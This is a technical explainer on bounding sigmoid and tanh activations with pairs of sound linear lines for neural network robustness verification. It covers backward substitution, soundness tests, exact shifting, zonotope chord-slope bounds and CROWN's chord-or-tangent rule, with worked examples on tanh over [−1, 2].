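# Linear bounds for sigmoid and tanh activations in neural network verification

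## Why verifiers replace S-shaped activations with straight lines

Neural network verification mathematically proves how a trained network behaves on every input in a chosen set. Testing can only sample such a set, which usually contains infinitely many points. Each neuron in the network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the result through a fixed nonlinear function called the activation. The weighted sums are easy to bound, but the activations make verification difficult. For the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent (tanh), two of the oldest activations, verifiers built for large networks commonly replace the curve with two straight lines, one above it and one below.

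Verifiers most often check local robustness. For a tanh network that correctly labels a photograph as a dog, this means checking whether any small change to the photograph can alter the label. *Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of a failure in which, after each pixel changes by at most 0.05, a network assigns a probability of 62% to "automobile" and 16% to "dog", though a person still sees a dog.

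Let x₀ be the original image, ε the largest change allowed in any pixel, and c the predicted class. The prediction is safe from a rival class t if the rival's score never exceeds the predicted class's score, that is, if f_t(x) − f_c(x) ≤ 0 for every image x within ε of x₀. The verifier checks this for each rival. There are too many images to check one by one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a benchmark of small images in which each of 3,072 colour values may move by 1/255. The allowed images form a box with 2 to the power 3,072 corners, and a proof has to cover the whole box at once. The largest ε for which a method finds such a proof is the certified radius of that image under that method.

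### Intervals, lines and soundness

A neuron computes a weighted sum z and outputs tanh(z). The verifier first derives an interval [l, u], called the pre-activation interval, that provably contains z for every image in the box. In the first layer the limits l and u are exact, because a linear function over a box takes its extreme values at corners and a formula gives them directly. In later layers they are estimates that can be wider than the true range of z.

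Over this interval the verifier chooses a linear relaxation, a pair of lines with

a₁z + b₁ ≤ tanh(z) ≤ a₂z + b₂ for every z in [l, u].

A line is sound if it stays on its side of the curve over the whole interval [l, u]. It can cross the curve outside the interval, because z never takes those values. A verifier is sound if it never excludes a value the network can take, and an unsound line at a single neuron can invalidate a proof about the whole network.

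More lines per neuron would follow the curve more closely, but the number of constraints would then grow exponentially from layer to layer. Kern, Antal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* that with exactly one lower and one upper line, a verifier also doesn't need a general linear-programming solver. Backward substitution reaches the same bound under mild conditions, and is much faster.

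### Backward substitution on two neurons

Backward substitution replaces each activation by one of its two lines, layer by layer from output to input, until only a linear function of the input remains. A network with two inputs and two tanh neurons is enough to show it. Let x₁ and x₂ be the changes to two pixels, measured in units of ε, so that each lies between −1 and 1. The neurons receive

z₁ = x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.5 and z₂ = x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.5,

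and the rival's score minus the predicted class's score is

d = tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂) − 1.2.

For the unchanged image, d is −1.2 and the prediction is correct. To prove the prediction robust, the verifier needs an upper bound on d that is at most 0.

Both neurons have the pre-activation interval [−1, 2]. One sound pair of lines there is 0.5z + 0.2664 above and 0.5z − 0.2664 below (constants rounded to four places), because tanh(z) − 0.5z peaks at 0.2664 near z = 0.881 and bottoms out at −0.2664 near z = −0.881. In d the first tanh has coefficient +1. To bound d from above the verifier must overestimate that term, so it inserts the upper line. The second tanh has coefficient −1: d is largest when this tanh is smallest, so the verifier inserts the lower line. The result is

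d ≤ (0.5z₁ + 0.2664) − (0.5z₂ − 0.2664) − 1.2 = 0.5(z₁ − z₂) − 0.6672.

Since z₁ − z₂ = x₂, the bound becomes 0.5x₂ − 0.6672, which is largest at x₂ = 1. So d ≤ −0.167, and no allowed change can alter the class. The true maximum of d is −0.276, at x₁ = −0.5 and x₂ = 1, so the bound from the lines is about 0.11 too high.

The argument is valid only because of the sign rule. Using the upper line at both neurons would cancel the 0.2664 constants and give a supposed upper bound of −0.7, well below a value the network reaches. For a lower bound on d, a positive coefficient takes the lower line and a negative coefficient takes the upper line.

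In a larger network, the verifier alternates between the same two steps. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) gives them in matrix form. The verifier starts from an upper bound Ah + d, where h holds the outputs of some layer and A the coefficients. It splits A into its positive part A₊ and its negative part A₋, applies the upper lines to A₊ and the lower lines to A₋, and collects the new slopes and constants. It then writes each z as the weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and repeats. When it reaches the input, it finds the maximum of the linear function over the input box, a step called concretisation. For a box of half-width ε around x₀, the maximum of Ax + d is Ax₀ + d plus ε times the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

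The lines at a layer depend on that layer's intervals, so the verifier has to run this procedure for every earlier layer before running it for the output. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced CROWN, one of the standard methods of this kind, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, and reported that it takes on the order of m²n³ operations in total for m layers of n neurons. To find a certified radius, CROWN runs a binary search over ε, and each trial value gives new intervals and therefore new lines. In *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues proved that backward substitution is sound on general computational graphs, not only plain stacks of layers, provided that the bounds for each operation are sound.

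### How a loose line spreads

The crudest sound lines on [−1, 2] are flat, with tanh(2) ≈ 0.964 as the upper bound and tanh(−1) ≈ −0.762 as the lower bound. In the same example, they give d ≤ 0.964 + 0.762 − 1.2 = 0.526. The proof now fails because flat lines ignore that both neurons depend on x₁ in the same way. With sloped lines, this shared dependence let x₁ cancel out of the bound.

Suppose the difference tanh(z₁) − tanh(z₂) feeds a tanh neuron in a second layer instead of the output. Its true range is [−0.924, 0.924], but the sloped lines give the neuron a pre-activation interval of [−1.033, 1.033], and the flat lines give it [−1.726, 1.726]. The wider interval includes more of the curve's bend, so the narrowest band between two parallel lines that contains tanh is about 0.32 high, compared with about 0.12 on the narrower interval. Looser bounds in the first layer therefore make the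 lines in the second layer looser too, and both errors carry into the third layer.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DualApp*, worked through a sigmoid network with two hidden layers of two neurons each. The true range of one output is [0.127, 0.392], but linear relaxation gave [0.039, 0.495], which is 72% wider. Lines that are sound on an overestimated interval remain sound on the true one inside it, so overestimation only reduces precision. This imprecision accumulates with depth, and much of the work on sigmoid and tanh relaxations is aimed at reducing it.

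### The shape of sigmoid and tanh

The sigmoid is σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which rises from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent is tanh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/(e^x + e^(−x)), which rises from −1 to 1. Their derivatives have simple forms in terms of the functions themselves:

σ′(x) = σ(x)(1 − σ(x)) and tanh′(x) = 1 − tanh²(x).

The derivatives of sigmoid and tanh increase until x = 0, where they peak at 1/4 and 1 respectively, and then decrease. Both curves are therefore convex (bending upwards) for x < 0 and concave (bending downwards) for x > 0. An increasing function that changes once from convex to concave is S-shaped, and the input where it changes, here 0, is its inflection point. Arctan has the same shape, and most constructions for tanh also work for it.

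Because tanh is symmetric about the origin, with tanh(−x) = −tanh(x), any method for finding upper lines also gives lower lines. If az + b is an upper line on the mirrored interval [−u, −l], then az − b is a lower line on [l, u]. The sigmoid has the same symmetry about the point (0, 1/2), since σ(−x) = 1 − σ(x).

The two functions are also rescaled copies of each other:

σ(x) = (1 + tanh(x/2))/2.

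If az + b bounds tanh from above on [l/2, u/2], then (a/4)x + (1 + b)/2 bounds the sigmoid from above on [l, u], and lower bounds convert the same way. For example, the upper line 0.5z + 0.2664 for tanh on [−1, 2] becomes 0.125x + 0.6332 for the sigmoid on [−2, 4]. In exact arithmetic, a construction for either function therefore also works for the other.

Sigmoid and tanh are older than the activations that now dominate image classifiers, but verifiers still have to handle them. The VNN-COMP 2026 benchmarks include sigmoids in networks for database systems, in a model that checks predicted power-grid settings against physical limits, and in a test of digit recognition on sheared images.

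### The contrast with ReLU

Most verification research has focused on the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which consists of two straight pieces. If l ≥ 0, the function equals z on the whole interval [l, u], and if u ≤ 0, it equals 0. In both cases the upper and lower lines match the function exactly, so the relaxation has no error. Error arises only on a crossing interval, where l < 0 < u, and a verifier can remove it by splitting the interval at 0 and treating the halves as separate cases. This takes a finite number of cases, though there may be as many as 2ⁿ for n such neurons.

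Sigmoid and tanh have no straight segments, so a linear approximation always leaves some error on an interval of positive width. On [0.5, 2], for example, ReLU is exactly z, but tanh is concave, and the line through its endpoints falls as much as 0.138 below the curve, near z = 1.14. Halving the width of an interval reduces the error roughly by a factor of four, so splitting can make the relaxation as accurate as a proof needs, but never exact. The lack of straight segments also rules out some exact methods. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Meng, Bai and colleagues, 2022) explains that encodings of a network as a logical or linear constraint problem are exact only for piecewise-linear activations, and that the verifier must relax any other activation before encoding the network.

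General activations such as tanh add comparatively little running time. In the CROWN experiments, they needed about 20% more computation than ReLU.

### What "unknown" means

A verifier is complete if it can prove every true property. Methods that rely on a single pass of linear relaxation are sound but incomplete. When the upper bound on d is at most 0, the property holds. When the bound is positive, either some allowed input changes the class or the slack in the lines has pushed the bound above 0. The bound alone doesn't show which, so the verifier reports "unknown". The flat lines above produced this result even though the network is robust.

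In the paper with the dog example, Zhang and colleagues show that the choice of lines can determine whether a verifier proves robustness. For a small sigmoid network, they needed to show that a certain score difference stays positive. One pair of lines at each neuron gave the range [0.177, 5.817], which proves robustness. Another gave [−0.079, 6.073], which is inconclusive because it includes negative values. The second pair was closer to the curve by area, so a good fit at each neuron separately does not guarantee the best bound at the output.

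To show that a property is false, a verifier needs a concrete input that violates it, and must search for one by means other than linear bounds. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entrant in VNN-COMP 2026, first searches for such an input with a gradient-based attack, then computes CROWN bounds and an optimised version of them, and answers "unknown" if neither step gives a definite result. Stronger tools then split the problem into smaller cases. Ladner and colleagues list the competition's scores as 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown", and a deduction of 150 for a wrong answer.

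### The running example: tanh on [−1, 2]

We can also compare the constructions numerically on the interval [−1, 2] from the two-neuron network. This crossing interval is not symmetric about 0, so the upper and lower lines are generally not mirror images of each other. Tanh is about −0.762 with slope 0.420 at the left end, and about 0.964 with slope 0.071 at the right end. Its slope reaches 1 at 0.

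A common measure of looseness is the relaxation area, the area between the upper and lower lines over [l, u]. For two straight lines, it equals the width of the interval times the vertical distance between the lines at the midpoint. The flat lines have an area of 5.18, and the pair with slope 0.5 has an area of 1.60. Each line of the second pair touches the curve at a tangent point, an input where the line and curve meet with the same slope. The tangent point is 0.881 for the upper line and −0.881 for the lower. Another useful line is the endpoint tangent, which meets the curve at one end of the interval and is tangent to it on the other side of 0.

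DeepZ, DeepPoly and CROWN, three verifiers from 2018 and 2019, bound tanh with different lines on the interval from l = −1 to u = 2. DeepZ and DeepPoly use the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two endpoints, while CROWN chooses between chords and tangents according to the curvature. The chord joins the curve's points at l and u, so its slope here is (0.964 + 0.762)/3 ≈ 0.575 and its equation is y ≈ 0.575z − 0.186. It lies above the curve from −1 to about −0.563 and below it from there to 2, so it is not a sound upper or lower bound on this interval.

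## How to test whether a line bounds the curve

A verifier has to prove that the bounds are sound for each neuron separately, often for thousands of neurons, each with its own interval [l, u]. The test therefore has to finish in a few steps and still cover every input in the interval.

### Why sampling does not prove a bound

Comparing a line with the curve at many inputs can miss violations between those inputs. For example, the line 0.5z + 0.265 is a candidate upper bound for tanh on [−1, 2]. At the thirteen inputs −1, −0.75, −0.5 and so on up to 2, it is above the curve by at least 0.003. But the bound is unsound, because tanh rises above the line between about z = 0.82 and z = 0.945, by as much as 0.0014 near z = 0.881.

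A finer grid would detect the error in this line but would still miss some similar ones. With slope 0.5, the curve comes closest to an upper line at z = ln(1 + √2) ≈ 0.8814. This number is irrational, so no grid of decimal fractions contains it. For any such grid, a line whose intercept is slightly too low can therefore pass at every grid point. More generally, Zhong and colleagues explain that an interval contains infinitely many inputs, so checking finitely many of them doesn't guarantee that the bound holds between them.

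Samples prove a bound when the verifier also knows a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the function can change between them. The slope of tanh lies between 0 and 1, so tanh(z) − 0.5z changes by at most 0.5 per unit of z. This difference is 0.2601 at the sample 0.75 and 0.2616 at the sample 1, so between them it cannot exceed 0.3234, the height it would reach if it rose at the maximum rate from both samples. The limits for the other gaps between samples are smaller. The thirteen samples therefore prove that 0.5z + 0.3234 is a sound upper bound, though its intercept is 0.057 higher than necessary.

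Kern and colleagues use a refined version of this argument for activations that lack a better test, placing each new sample where the current limit is weakest. Sigmoid and tanh allow a better test because their shape leaves only a few inputs where a line can come closest to the curve.

### Where the gap is smallest

Let φ be an S-shaped activation and mz + b a candidate upper line. The gap between them is

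g(z) = mz + b − φ(z),

and the line is sound exactly when the smallest value of g on [l, u] is at least 0. Since g is continuous and the interval includes its ends, g reaches a smallest value somewhere. If that happens strictly inside the interval, the derivative of g is 0 there, which means φ′(z) = m. So the gap can be smallest only at l, at u, or at an input where the curve's slope equals the line's slope.

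An equal-slope point is an input where the curve's slope equals the line's slope m. Its location depends on m but not on the intercept b. It is a tangent point only if the line also touches the curve there.

An S-shaped function has at most two equal-slope points for any m, because its derivative strictly increases up to the inflection point and strictly decreases after it, taking each value at most once on either side. Let B be the peak slope, which is 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Zhong and colleagues prove that for every m strictly between 0 and B there are exactly two equal-slope points, one on each side of 0. Their proof relies on these functions being bounded. If the slope stayed above some positive number, the curve would eventually leave its range, so the slope must fall towards 0 in both directions and take every value between 0 and B on each side. At m = B the only equal-slope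 point is 0. For m > B or m ≤ 0 there are none, so only the two ends of the interval need checking.

### The four-point lemma

These facts give the four-point lemma of Zhong and colleagues. An upper line mz + b with m > 0 is sound on [l, u] if and only if

(i) φ(l) ≤ ml + b and φ(u) ≤ mu + b, and

(ii) φ(z) ≤ mz + b at every equal-slope point z in [l, u].

A sound upper line is on or above the curve everywhere in the interval, so it meets both conditions. Conversely, if both conditions hold, the gap is at least 0 at every point they cover. The gap is smallest at one of those points, so it is at least 0 on the whole interval. For a lower line, the inequalities reverse.

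The line 0.575z + 0.1 shows why condition (ii) matters. Its equal-slope points for tanh are near −0.778 and 0.778, and as an upper line on [−1, 2] it gives these comparisons:

| Input | Line | tanh | Line minus tanh |
|---|---|---|---|
| l = −1 | −0.475 | −0.762 | 0.286 |
| −0.778 | −0.348 | −0.652 | 0.304 |
| 0.778 | 0.548 | 0.652 | −0.104 |
| u = 2 | 1.250 | 0.964 | 0.286 |

The line is well above the curve at both endpoints but falls below it in between. In the two-neuron network, using it as the upper line with the sound lower line 0.575z − 0.204 would give d ≤ −0.321. That bound is false, because the true maximum of d is −0.276. The chord passes both endpoint checks on any interval, since it meets the curve there with a gap of exactly 0, even when it crosses the curve in between, as it does here.

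Two of the lemma's four comparisons are always enough to decide whether a line is sound. The equal-slope points are p and q, with p ≤ 0 ≤ q. The derivative of the gap is m − φ′(z), which is positive to the left of p, negative between p and q, and positive to the right of q. For an upper line, the gap is therefore smallest at l or q if q lies in the interval, and at l or u otherwise, so only those two points need to be compared. For a lower line, the two points are u and p if p lies in the interval, and l and u otherwise.

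### A version without cases

Condition (ii) applies to an equal-slope point only if that point lies in [l, u]. An ordinary program can check this with an if-statement. The system of Zhong and colleagues cannot, because it proves robustness to outsiders while keeping the network's weights secret, and announcing which case holds would reveal something about l and u, which depend on those weights. They therefore prove a second version whose conditions are the same in every case. For 0 < m ≤ B, an upper line is sound on [l, u] if

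(i) φ(l) ≤ ml + b and φ(u) ≤ mu + b,

(ii) φ(p) ≤ mp + b, and

(iii) (u − q)(mq + b − φ(q)) ≥ 0.

The proof again depends on where the gap can be smallest. Conditions (i) and (ii) cover l, u and p. If q lies strictly inside the interval, then u − q is positive, so by (iii) the gap at q is at least 0. If q lies outside, the gap there doesn't affect soundness. The lower-line version swaps the roles of p and q, so the line must be on or below the curve at l, u and q, and (p − l)(φ(p) − mp − b) must be at least 0.

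Condition (ii) follows from the other two. The gap rises up to p and falls from there to q, so the gap at p is at least as large as the gap at any point up to q. If l ≤ q, the gap at p is therefore at least the gap at l, which is non-negative by (i). If l > q, then u > q, so the gap at q is non-negative by (iii), and the gap at p is at least as large.

This version is sufficient but not necessary, so it rejects some sound lines, such as 0.05z + 0.9 on [−1, 2]. This line is above tanh throughout the interval, with a gap of 0.036 at the right end. Its right equal-slope point, q ≈ 2.178, is beyond u, and the line is still above the curve there. In (iii) the first factor is negative and the second is positive, so the line fails the test.

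The rejected line is looser than it needs to be. If its intercept drops to about 0.864, the line touches the curve at u = 2, lies below it at q, and passes. Zhong and colleagues also prove that every line CROWN selects passes this version of the test. CROWN's upper line either touches the curve at q, which makes the product in (iii) zero, or is a chord with q at or beyond u, where the line is no longer above the curve.

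### From a test to a construction

The same few points also show how to build a sound line. Fix any slope m. The line mz + b is an upper bound exactly when b ≥ φ(z) − mz for every z in [l, u], so the smallest sound intercept is the maximum of φ(z) − mz. That maximum can occur only at l, at u or at an equal-slope point:

upper intercept = the largest value of φ(x) − mx,

lower intercept = the smallest value of φ(x) − mx,

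where x runs over l, u and the equal-slope points in [l, u]. Kern and colleagues call this exact shifting, since it amounts to sliding a line of fixed slope up or down until it just touches the curve. It works for every real m, including zero and negative slopes. A badly chosen slope gives a loose line but never an unsound one, and this lets their verifier adjust slopes by gradient descent without proving soundness again at each step. Including an equal-slope point from outside [l, u] by mistake is also harmless to soundness. It can only push the upper intercept up or the lower one down.

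The equal-slope points have closed formulas. For tanh, the slope is 1 − tanh²(z), and setting it equal to m gives tanh(z) = ±√(1 − m), so

z = ±artanh √(1 − m), for 0 < m ≤ 1.

For the sigmoid, let s = σ(z). The slope is s(1 − s), and s(1 − s) = m is a quadratic equation with the solutions

s = 1/2 ± √(1/4 − m), for 0 < m ≤ 1/4.

Inverting the sigmoid then gives z = log(s/(1 − s)). This formula agrees with the one for tanh under the rescaling that relates the two functions. For example, the slope 0.575 for tanh on [−1, 2] becomes 0.144 for the sigmoid on [−2, 4]. At that slope, s is 0.826 or 0.174, so the equal-slope points are ±1.557, twice the ±0.778 found for tanh.

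The tanh formula uses the inverse hyperbolic tangent, artanh, and replacing it with arctan produces unsound lines. For example, at slope 0.575, arctan would place the points at ±0.578 and give an upper intercept of 0.189, but a sound upper intercept must be at least 0.204.

Applied to the running example, exact shifting gives the following pairs of parallel lines:

| Slope | Upper intercept | Touches at | Lower intercept | Touches at | Relaxation area |
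|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.964 | 2 | −0.762 | −1 | 5.18 |
| 0.5 | 0.266 | 0.881 | −0.266 | −0.881 | 1.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.117 | 0.615 | −0.436 | 2 | 1.66 |
| 1 | 0.238 | −1 | −1.036 | 2 | 3.82 |

At slope 0.5, both lines touch the curve at points where the curve's slope is also 0.5. At slope 0.7, the lower line touches at an end of the interval, while the upper line still touches where the curve's slope matches its own. At slope 1, both lines touch at the ends of the interval.

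Kern and colleagues show that some slopes are never worth using. For upper lines, they consider the upper convex hull of the curve, which has the shape of a string stretched tightly over it from l to u. For tanh on [−1, 2], the hull is straight from the left end to z ≈ 0.458 and then follows the curve, so its slope falls from 0.816 to 0.071. They prove that if an upper line's slope is outside the hull's range, another sound line is lower everywhere in the interval except at one end. The original line touches the curve only at that end, so turning it about the point of contact lowers it everywhere else. For example, the flat upper line touches at z = 2, and the tangent there, roughly 0.071z + 0.823, is lower at every other input in the interval. For lower lines on the same interval, the useful slopes run from 0.420 to 0.582.

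The formulas also save time. Kern and colleagues compared exact shifting with their general method, which first encloses the activation between piecewise linear functions using Lipschitz constants. On a tanh network with six layers of 500 neurons, before the slopes were tuned to improve the output bound, both methods certified 16 of 100 images. Exact shifting took 201 seconds in total, and the general method took 541. On a sigmoid network of the same size, both certified 29 images, with exact shifting taking 205 seconds and the general method 257.

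### The parallel pair at the chord slope

Some verifiers need the upper and lower lines to be parallel. They describe the possible values of a layer as a zonotope, which is the set of all points equal to a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. A linear map turns one zonotope into another exactly, but an activation does not. The verifier therefore replaces φ(z) by mz plus an error that ranges over an interval, which is the same as bounding φ(z) between two parallel lines of slope m.

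Koller, Ladner and Althoff (2024), in *Set-Based Training for Neural Network Verification*, take the slope of the chord,

m = (φ(u) − φ(l))/(u − l),

and compute the two intercepts from the ends and the equal-slope points, as in exact shifting. The chord itself may cross the curve, but its slope is always usable. By the mean value theorem the curve has this slope somewhere strictly between l and u, so at least one equal-slope point lies inside the interval.

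On [−1, 2] the chord slope is m ≈ 0.5752, so √(1 − m) ≈ 0.6518 and the equal-slope points are ±0.778. The values of tanh(x) − mx are −0.186 at both ends, −0.204 at −0.778 and 0.204 at 0.778. The two end values agree because m is the slope of the chord. The pair is therefore

0.575z − 0.204 ≤ tanh(z) ≤ 0.575z + 0.204,

with the constants rounded. The lines are 0.408 apart, and the relaxation area is 1.22, smaller than for any pair in the table. In the two-neuron network this pair gives d ≤ −0.217, compared with −0.167 from the lines of slope 0.5.

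Koller and colleagues prove that the area of this pair is never larger than that of DeepZ's pair, for any S-shaped function and any interval. DeepZ's slope k is the smaller of the curve's slopes at l and u, and its two lines are φ(u) − φ(l) − k(u − l) apart. Let v and w be the inputs where φ(x) − mx is smallest and largest, chosen so that v ≤ w. The chord-slope lines are then

φ(w) − φ(v) − m(w − v)

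apart. The chord slope m is at least k, because k is the smallest slope of the curve on the interval. Replacing m by k can therefore only increase this distance, to φ(w) − φ(v) − k(w − v). The curve also rises by at least k per unit between l and v and between w and u. Extending the range from [v, w] to [l, u] therefore adds at least as much to the rise of the curve as to the subtracted term, and the result is DeepZ's distance.

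The practical gain is harder to measure. Koller and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits while propagating zonotopes through them, using either the chord-slope pair of lines or DeepZ's pair. A single zonotope pass then proved robustness for 96.1% of test images with the chord-slope pair and 94.4% with DeepZ's. These are averages over the best three of five runs, and the DeepZ runs had a standard deviation of 2.6 points, more than the difference between the averages. The best single runs were closer, at 96.25% and 96.04%.

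*From Points to Sets* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) uses the chord-slope pair in a controller for a simulated quadrotor that carries a hanging load through a gate. A small tanh network compresses the aircraft's state from 16 numbers to 8, and the controller checks safety conditions on the result. The quadrotor avoided collision in one of five runs when the controller checked only the best estimate of the state, and in all five when it checked a zonotope of possible states. In 4.1% of individual checks, checking the zonotope detected a danger that checking the single estimate had missed. The lines make the step through the tanh network sound, but the full system has no formal guarantee because the error of its learned model of the aircraft's motion is still too large.

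The chord slope is close to the best slope for parallel lines on [−1, 2]. Changing the slope to 0.582 makes the lower line touch the curve near −0.770 and at u = 2, and reduces the area between the lines from 1.22 to 1.19. Backward substitution does not need parallel lines, and exact shifting can use a different slope for each. Pairing the upper line of slope 0.7 from the table with the lower line of slope 0.575 gives an area of 1.15, which is smaller than any parallel pair can achieve on this interval.

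## CROWN's choice of chord or tangent by curvature

Exact shifting can turn a line of any slope into a sound bound, but it doesn't determine which slope to use. CROWN chooses the slope based on the activation's curvature. In the 2018 CROWN paper, Zhang and colleagues sort the neurons of each layer by the signs of l and u, which determine how the curve bends over the interval. The same rules cover sigmoid, tanh and arctan, as *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (2024) points out.

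Below, m is the slope of the chord and t is a tangent point.

### Intervals on one side of 0

If l ≥ 0, the curve is concave on the whole interval. A concave curve lies on or above each of its chords, so the chord is a sound lower line, with slope m and intercept φ(l) − ml. It is also the best one, because any sound lower line is on or below the curve at l and u, and therefore on or below the chord everywhere in between.

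The upper line is the tangent at any point t in [l, u], with slope φ′(t) and intercept φ(t) − tφ′(t). As z increases, the gap between this tangent and the curve changes at the rate φ′(t) − φ′(z). On a concave stretch φ′ decreases, so the rate is negative to the left of t and positive to the right. The gap therefore shrinks to 0 at t and grows after it, so it is never negative.

If u ≤ 0, the curve is convex, so the chord is the upper line and the tangent at any point in the interval is a lower line. The proofs are the same as in the concave case, with the inequalities reversed.

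For tanh on [0.5, 2], for example, the chord gives the lower line 0.335z + 0.295, and the tangent at the midpoint 1.25 gives the upper line 0.280z + 0.498. The relaxation area is 0.20. On the mirrored interval [−2, −0.5], the chord 0.335z − 0.295 becomes the upper line and the tangent 0.280z − 0.498 becomes the lower line. Zhang and colleagues allow any tangent point in the interval, while Zhong and colleagues describe a version that always uses the midpoint.

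### Endpoint tangents on crossing intervals

On a crossing interval the curve bends both ways, so neither argument covers the whole interval. CROWN then uses endpoint tangents. The upper line passes through the curve's left end and touches the curve at a point t ≥ 0. Its slope is φ′(t) and its intercept is φ(l) − lφ′(t), where t solves

φ′(t) = (φ(t) − φ(l))/(t − l).

The lower line passes through the right end and touches the curve at a point t ≤ 0. Its slope is φ′(t) and its intercept is φ(u) − uφ′(t), where t solves

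φ′(t) = (φ(u) − φ(t))/(u − t).

These equations have no closed-form solution for sigmoid or tanh, so verifiers find t numerically, usually by bisection.

To see why the upper line is sound, consider all lines through the left end. Let

S(z) = (φ(z) − φ(l))/(z − l)

be the slope of the segment from the left end to the curve's point at z. A line through the left end with slope a is on or above the curve at z exactly when a ≥ S(z). It is therefore a sound upper line exactly when a is at least the largest value of S on the interval, and the lowest such line has a slope equal to that value.

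The derivative of S shows where the largest value occurs:

S′(z) = (φ′(z) − S(z))/(z − l).

S(z) is the curve's average slope between l and z. It rises while the curve's slope at z is greater than S(z) and falls once that slope is smaller. Up to z = 0 the curve is convex, so its slope at z exceeds S(z) and S rises.

Beyond 0, it helps to extend the tangent at z back to l, where its height is

H(z) = φ(z) − φ′(z)(z − l).

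Rearranging φ′(z) > S(z) shows that S increases exactly when H(z) < φ(l). At z = 0, H(0) < φ(l) because φ is convex for negative inputs and a convex curve lies above its tangents. H increases for positive z, since its derivative is −φ″(z)(z − l) and φ″ is negative there. As z grows large, the tangent flattens and H approaches the upper limit of φ, which is above φ(l). H therefore equals φ(l) at exactly one positive z, the tangent point t.

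S therefore increases up to t and decreases after it. Zhong and colleagues prove this as a lemma for bounded S-shaped functions. The line through the left end with slope S(t) = φ′(t) therefore lies on or above the curve at every z ≥ l. The lower line follows by reflection.

For tanh with l = −1, the tangent at 0 is the line z, which equals −1 at l, below the curve's value of −0.762. The tangent at 2 equals 0.752 at l, above the curve. The tangent at 0.458 passes through the curve's left endpoint.

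### When the chord is sound

The tangent point t depends on l but not on u, so it can lie beyond the interval. In that case S is still rising at u, so its largest value on the interval is S(u), the chord's slope m. The chord is then sound and lower than the endpoint tangent everywhere except at l, where the two meet.

This gives a test that does not require t. S has not passed its maximum at u exactly when S′(u) ≥ 0, which means φ′(u) ≥ m. If instead φ′(u) < m, then t lies inside the interval and S(t) is larger than m, so the curve rises above the chord at t. Hence:

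- The chord is a sound upper line exactly when the curve's slope at u is at least m.
- The chord is a sound lower line exactly when the curve's slope at l is at least m.

The lower rule is the mirror image of the upper one. Both rules also hold on one-sided intervals. If l ≥ 0, for example, the curve's slope decreases from l to u, so the chord's slope m satisfies φ′(l) > m > φ′(u), and the chord is a lower bound but not an upper one.

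The two conditions cannot hold together, because the chord's slope is the average of the curve's slope over the interval:

m = (1/(u − l)) ∫ φ′(z) dz, integrated from l to u.

The slopes at the two ends of an interval cannot both be at least m, the curve's average slope over the interval. The curve's slope has a single peak, so strictly inside the interval it is larger than the smaller of the two end slopes. If both end slopes were at least m, the slope would exceed m everywhere inside, and so would its average, which is a contradiction. Both end slopes can be less than m, and for sigmoid and tanh they always are on an interval symmetric about 0, because the slope is smallest at the two ends.

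The test requires little extra computation because the verifier already uses φ(l) and φ(u) for the chord and can compute the slope at u from φ(u). When the chord passes, the verifier can skip the numerical search for that line.

Other papers state the same choice differently. Zhang and colleagues solve for t first and use the chord instead when t is at or beyond the end of the interval. Zhong and colleagues also solve for t first, but they use its position to separate all the cases for the upper line. They use an endpoint tangent when t is inside the interval, the chord when t ≥ u, and an ordinary tangent when t ≤ l, which means that the curve is concave throughout. *Fastened CROWN* (2019) compares H(u), the height at l of the tangent drawn at u, with φ(l). This is equivalent to the test above, since H(u) ≥ φ(l) rearranges to φ′(u) ≤ m.

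An implementation that leaves out the chord on crossing intervals loses precision but remains sound, because the endpoint tangent is above the curve for every z ≥ l. LeCates and Wu (2026), in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks*, give the sigmoid rules in this shorter form and state that on a crossing interval the chord cuts through the curve and cannot be a sound bound. This is true of tanh on [−1, 2] but not of every crossing interval, as the second example below shows.

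### The complete rule

The following table gives CROWN's lines for every interval with l < u.

| Interval | Slope test | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|---|
| l ≥ 0 | not needed | tangent at any t in [l, u] | chord |
| u ≤ 0 | not needed | chord | tangent at any t in [l, u] |
| l < 0 < u | φ′(u) ≥ m | chord | endpoint tangent through the right end |
| l < 0 < u | φ′(l) ≥ m | endpoint tangent through the left end | chord |
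| l < 0 < u | neither holds | endpoint tangent through the left end | endpoint tangent through the right end |

If l = u, the chord's slope is 0/0, so Zhong and colleagues use the tangent at that point for both lines. They compute lower lines with the upper-line code by applying it to the reflected function −φ(−x) on [−u, −l] and reflecting the result back. This works even for an S-shaped function without the symmetry of tanh.

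The rule relies on the curvature changing only once. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2024) apply CROWN to networks that approximate the solutions of differential equations. To bound the error in such an equation, they have to bound the network's derivatives as well as its output, so they also need linear bounds on φ′. The bell-shaped derivative of tanh changes from convex to concave near −0.658 and back to convex near 0.658, so the table above does not cover it.

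### Two worked intervals

The running example, tanh on [−1, 2], needs two endpoint tangents. The interval [−2, 0.3] also crosses 0, but its upper line is the chord.

| | [−1, 2] | [−2, 0.3] |
|---|---|---|
| Curve's slope at l | 0.420 | 0.071 |
| Curve's slope at u | 0.071 | 0.915 |
| Chord's slope m | 0.575 | 0.546 |
| Upper line | 0.816z + 0.055 | 0.546z + 0.128 |
| Upper line touches at | −1 and 0.458 | −2 and 0.3 |
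| Lower line | 0.582z − 0.199 | 0.978z − 0.002 |
| Lower line touches at | −0.770 and 2 | −0.149 and 0.3 |
| Relaxation area | 1.11 | 1.14 |

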